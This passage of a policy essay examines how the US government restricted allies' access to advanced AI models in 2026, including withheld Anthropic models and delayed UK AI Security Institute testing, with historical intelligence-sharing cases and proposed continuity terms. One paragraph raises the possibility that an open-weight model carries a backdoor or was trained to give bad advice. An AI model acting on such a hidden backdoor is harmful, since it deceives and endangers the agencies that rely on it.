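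Critics also doubt that such controls work. Chatham House argues that restrictions on a valuable technology never entirely stop its spread, and that holding back a finished model does not slow research on the next one. RUSI expects countries that feel shut out to rely more on models with openly published weights, many of them Chinese. Singapore has already built part of its national AI programme on one of these, Alibaba's Qwen. These arguments are persuasive about the long run, but a short delay could still give defenders time to repair their systems.

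### Britain's testers wait their turn

The second interruption involved AISI. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum on testing AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two countries' testing institutes would develop a common approach, share information about models' abilities and risks, consider exchanging staff, and carry out at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model".

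The memorandum is of limited value for AISI's most important work, which is on models that the public cannot yet use. AISI gets those models from the developers under voluntary agreements. The memorandum created a good working relationship between the two groups of officials, but it did not oblige the US government to let developers share any particular model with the UK.

On 25 September news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) yet. Officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted an explanation for why the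 American review should come first: "Because they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

This time a request was enough, without an export licence or a letter with penalties. Anthropic had particular reason to comply, because Lutnick could bring back the June controls whenever he decided that circumstances had changed. The request also followed naturally from the June order, which puts American agencies ahead of all other trusted partners. If officials regard AISI as one of those partners, it will normally have to wait.

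The security argument for waiting has some force. A new model may find hundreds of flaws in software that American agencies use, and each additional tester who learns of them could leak them before they are repaired. But AISI might find a flaw that the Americans missed, and because British and American agencies use much of the same software, repairing it would protect both countries.

Waiting could also leave little time for British tests. If a developer allows six weeks for outside testing before a launch, and American agencies use their full 30 days first, AISI has 12 days left. It could still run its standard tests but would struggle to investigate anything surprising. The company would also be reluctant to postpone the launch because of a late British result.

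The Trump administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said AISI would keep its access to models before release. About two weeks had passed since the first reports, though the companies may have held models back for longer.

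The minister's statement is reassuring about AISI's position in October, but less so about what would happen in the next disagreement. The unpublished American framework for early access could still rule out such sharing, and even American companies had trouble finding out who could join the "trusted partner" programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the rules as a mystery outside the administration.

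### If the models had been classified

The two reversals may make withdrawal look less dangerous than it would be for a classified model. Fable had a very large number of public users, and news outlets reported its disappearance within hours. Anthropic published its objections the same evening. Customers complained, one sued, and foreign leaders raised the matter with American officials at a summit.

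If the US agency in the running case cut off the British agency from a classified model, almost none of this could happen. The US agency would not need a disputed reading of export law, because it could withdraw its disclosure approval or mark new answers NOFORN. British officials could not say publicly what they had lost. A court would probably not hear their case, and no paying customers would take their side. The developer might not even know that the British agency had been using the model.

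The cutoff would also be more precise. In June Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so the ban hurt American users as much as anyone else, which probably helped to shorten it. An agency that hosts a classified model knows the nationality and clearance of every user. It could exclude British staff within a minute without disrupting American staff, which makes exclusion more tempting.

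A substitute would also be harder to find. Anthropic's other models kept working in June, so most customers could switch to a slightly worse one. An ally that loses access to a classified model may find no other model trained on the same secret files.

Allies would have an advantage they lacked in June, because a classified exchange normally runs in both directions. Britain supplies intelligence and expertise that American agencies want. British officials would need to raise the withdrawal quietly, but they could use channels that hospitals and software companies do not have, and their American counterparts would have a professional reason to listen.

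### Earlier suspensions of sharing

Governments have often used access to secrets to pressure allies, or withheld it on principle. Three earlier cases and the two from 2026 differ in what triggered the suspension and how long it lasted.

| Case | What stopped | Main reason | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, from 1985 | Much American military intelligence, and joint exercises | New Zealand refused visits by ships that might carry nuclear weapons | Decades, easing gradually | Five Eyes membership, and intelligence from Britain and Australia |
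| Ukraine, March 2025 | American intelligence for the war, and some commercial satellite images | Pressure to negotiate with Russia | About a week | Intelligence from European countries |
| United States, autumn 2025 (reported) | British intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean | Britain feared complicity in unlawful killings | Unclear | Nearly all other British sharing |
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fear of misuse by hostile states | 18 days, longer for some foreign users of Mythos | Anthropic's other models |
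| AISI, September 2026 | Early tests of new OpenAI and Anthropic models | American agencies wanted to test first | At least two weeks | The 2024 memorandum |

New Zealand's case lasted longest because neither side would change its policy. In February 1985, David Lange's government turned away an American destroyer because Washington would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The United States reduced intelligence sharing and in 1986 suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. Australia continued to share its own intelligence, but originator control prevented it from freely passing on American material. New Zealand stayed in Five Eyes but for years benefited less from membership. By about 2010, New Zealand and the United States had restored most of their cooperation, with New Zealand's nuclear policy still in place.

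The Ukrainian case is closer to a dispute over hosted AI. In early March 2025, after Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended its accounts on a government service that distributed satellite pictures from the company Maxar. The pictures were commercial and unclassified, but American officials could cut off access because Ukraine received them through a US government programme. Sharing resumed on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire. Ukrainian troops lost ground in Russia's Kursk region that week, but they were already struggling there, so it is hard to say how much the pause contributed.

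The pressure worked within a week, partly because Ukraine had no equivalent source of intelligence. France continued to supply intelligence but could not replace everything the Americans had provided. A supplier would know that an ally dependent on a hosted model for its air defence was in a similar position.

CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain, the smaller partner, had stopped giving the United States information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean after American forces began to sink them, because it did not want to help with attacks it considered illegal. The British government would not discuss intelligence matters, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, disputed the report. If the report was accurate, Britain stopped sharing intelligence on one subject without damaging the rest of the relationship.

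It would be hard to withdraw intelligence that had already been used to train an AI model. If an American agency had trained a model on ten years of British reports about Caribbean shipping, Britain could stop sending new reports but could not take back what the model had learned. The agency could keep using the model to find boats. A British government that wants to stay free to object should therefore agree on forbidden uses before it hands over the files.

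In all five cases, the government could restore what it had stopped without new legislation, which was not true after the 1946 cut-off. This allowed quick reversals, but it also made an ally's access depend on the mood of officials in one or two offices.

### Building and borrowing alternatives

The most ambitious protection is a model that no foreign government can switch off. RUSI lists several responses to the American measures. The European Commission has proposed a law to expand cloud computing and AI infrastructure, along with a strategy for open-source tools. Britain has its industrial consortium for a sovereign model. Latin America and South-East Asia already had regional projects, Latam-GPT and SEA-LION. RUSI doubts that these efforts will produce real independence, and that seems right for now. A sovereign model may still run on American chips, and the Oxford blueprint for joint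 development shows how far even several rich countries together lag behind in computing power.

A weaker sovereign model can still be valuable in an emergency, when the alternative is no model at all. The British agency in the running case could use the American model for daily work and keep a British or open model ready for the most urgent jobs, such as sorting alarms from hospital networks. It would need to test the backup regularly and make its software work with both models. This would cost far less than trying to match the best American models.

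The cheapest way for a government to prepare for losing access is to download open-weight models, which it can keep using whatever the developer or the developer's government decides. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, though, and an intelligence agency would have to consider whether one contained a backdoor. Running the model on an isolated network would reduce the risk of data theft, but not the risk that the model had been trained to give bad advice.

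Buying from a second American company offers only limited protection. In June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), so a customer who had moved there from Anthropic would have found the newest model restricted too. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services, but the June controls were imposed and lifted in less time than a lawsuit normally takes.

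Allies can also make agreements with one another. Britain concluded AI agreements with both Australia and Canada in 2026. Such partners can pool testers, compare results and warn each other about a dangerous model, and they do not need American permission if they use their own findings. They cannot give each other access to Mythos, so the agreements protect them better against being uninformed than against losing a service. If AISI lost early access again, Australian and Canadian testers would probably lose it too, or be under pressure not to share what they had.

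Chatham House has argued for wider coordination among middle powers. Events at Evian support its argument, because each government there had a reason to seek its own exemption, and the first to get one would have less interest in helping the others. If Britain, France, Canada, Japan and others had asked together for a published list of criteria, Lutnick might have found it harder to satisfy a few of them with individual favours. They could also offer things Washington wants, including test results, cooperation against theft and, in Japan's case, money for joint research.

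The weakness of such a coalition is that its members depend on Washington to very different degrees. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops, while Britain relies on American help with its nuclear weapons. If the coalition threatened to withhold chips or intelligence, the United States could retaliate against these members in areas that matter more to them than AI. Coordination is most likely to last if the group asks for things the United States can easily provide, such as notice and written reasons.

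### Terms on notice and continuity

Allies could write some of these protections into the agreement under which they receive a model. Besides a year's notice for ending the whole agreement, as in the MDA, they need rules for withdrawing one model, because the reasons for doing so vary in urgency. The following terms are an original suggestion for hosted access to a classified model:

| Reason for withdrawal | Notice | What the ally keeps in the meantime |
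|---|---|---|
| A spy or security failure at the ally's site | None | Urgent queries, which American staff run on its behalf |
| A dangerous fault in the model | None | The previous version of the model |
| The supplier needs the computers in a crisis | 72 hours | A guaranteed minimum for named emergency uses |
| A political dispute or a change of policy | 90 days | Full access, with limits on unusually heavy use |

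The measure in the second row would have changed the June case most. Anthropic already had an older model, Opus 4.8, that could handle many of the same tasks, and later sent blocked Fable requests to it. A government agreement could similarly require the host to keep the last approved version ready, with the ally's software already adapted to it.

The fourth row deals with the Ukrainian problem. A supplier could still end access over a quarrel, but not so quickly that the ally had to give in within a week. American officials might object that 90 days would give an unfriendly government time to extract as much as possible from the model. Limits on heavy use would reduce that risk, as would a classified host's ability to log every question.

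The written reason for a suspension should reach a named official in the ally's government within a day, and the agreement should specify what would end the suspension. That could be a successful inspection by the joint team after a security failure, or a repair checked by both countries' testers after a fault in the model. Anthropic spent most of June trying to find out what would satisfy several American agencies, and an ally with less technical knowledge of the model would have a harder time.

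No agreement can force a determined president to keep a service running on American computers. But terms like these would make a breach obvious to the officials who negotiated them and to legislators with clearances, and would give the ally's supporters in Washington a specific commitment to cite. They would also make honest mistakes less likely, because an export official who had to check a list of protected allied users before signing a letter might leave those users out of it.

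The terms for the weights that the Australian agency wants would have to address the opposite problem, which is that the copy keeps working after the supplier objects. Australia could promise to limit the model to a short list of emergency uses during a dispute, and to let inspectors confirm that it had done so. In return, the United States would keep sending fixes for dangerous faults, but not new capabilities. Both governments would have a reason to keep this bargain, since an unrepaired model in Canberra could endanger American networks too.

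Without needing anyone's agreement, the British agency could turn off its access to the American model for a day twice a year. It would not warn its analysts, who would have to watch the government's networks with the backup model and their own skills. If they missed intrusions that the American model would have caught, the agency would know what it could miss after a withdrawal and could hire or train people before one happened.
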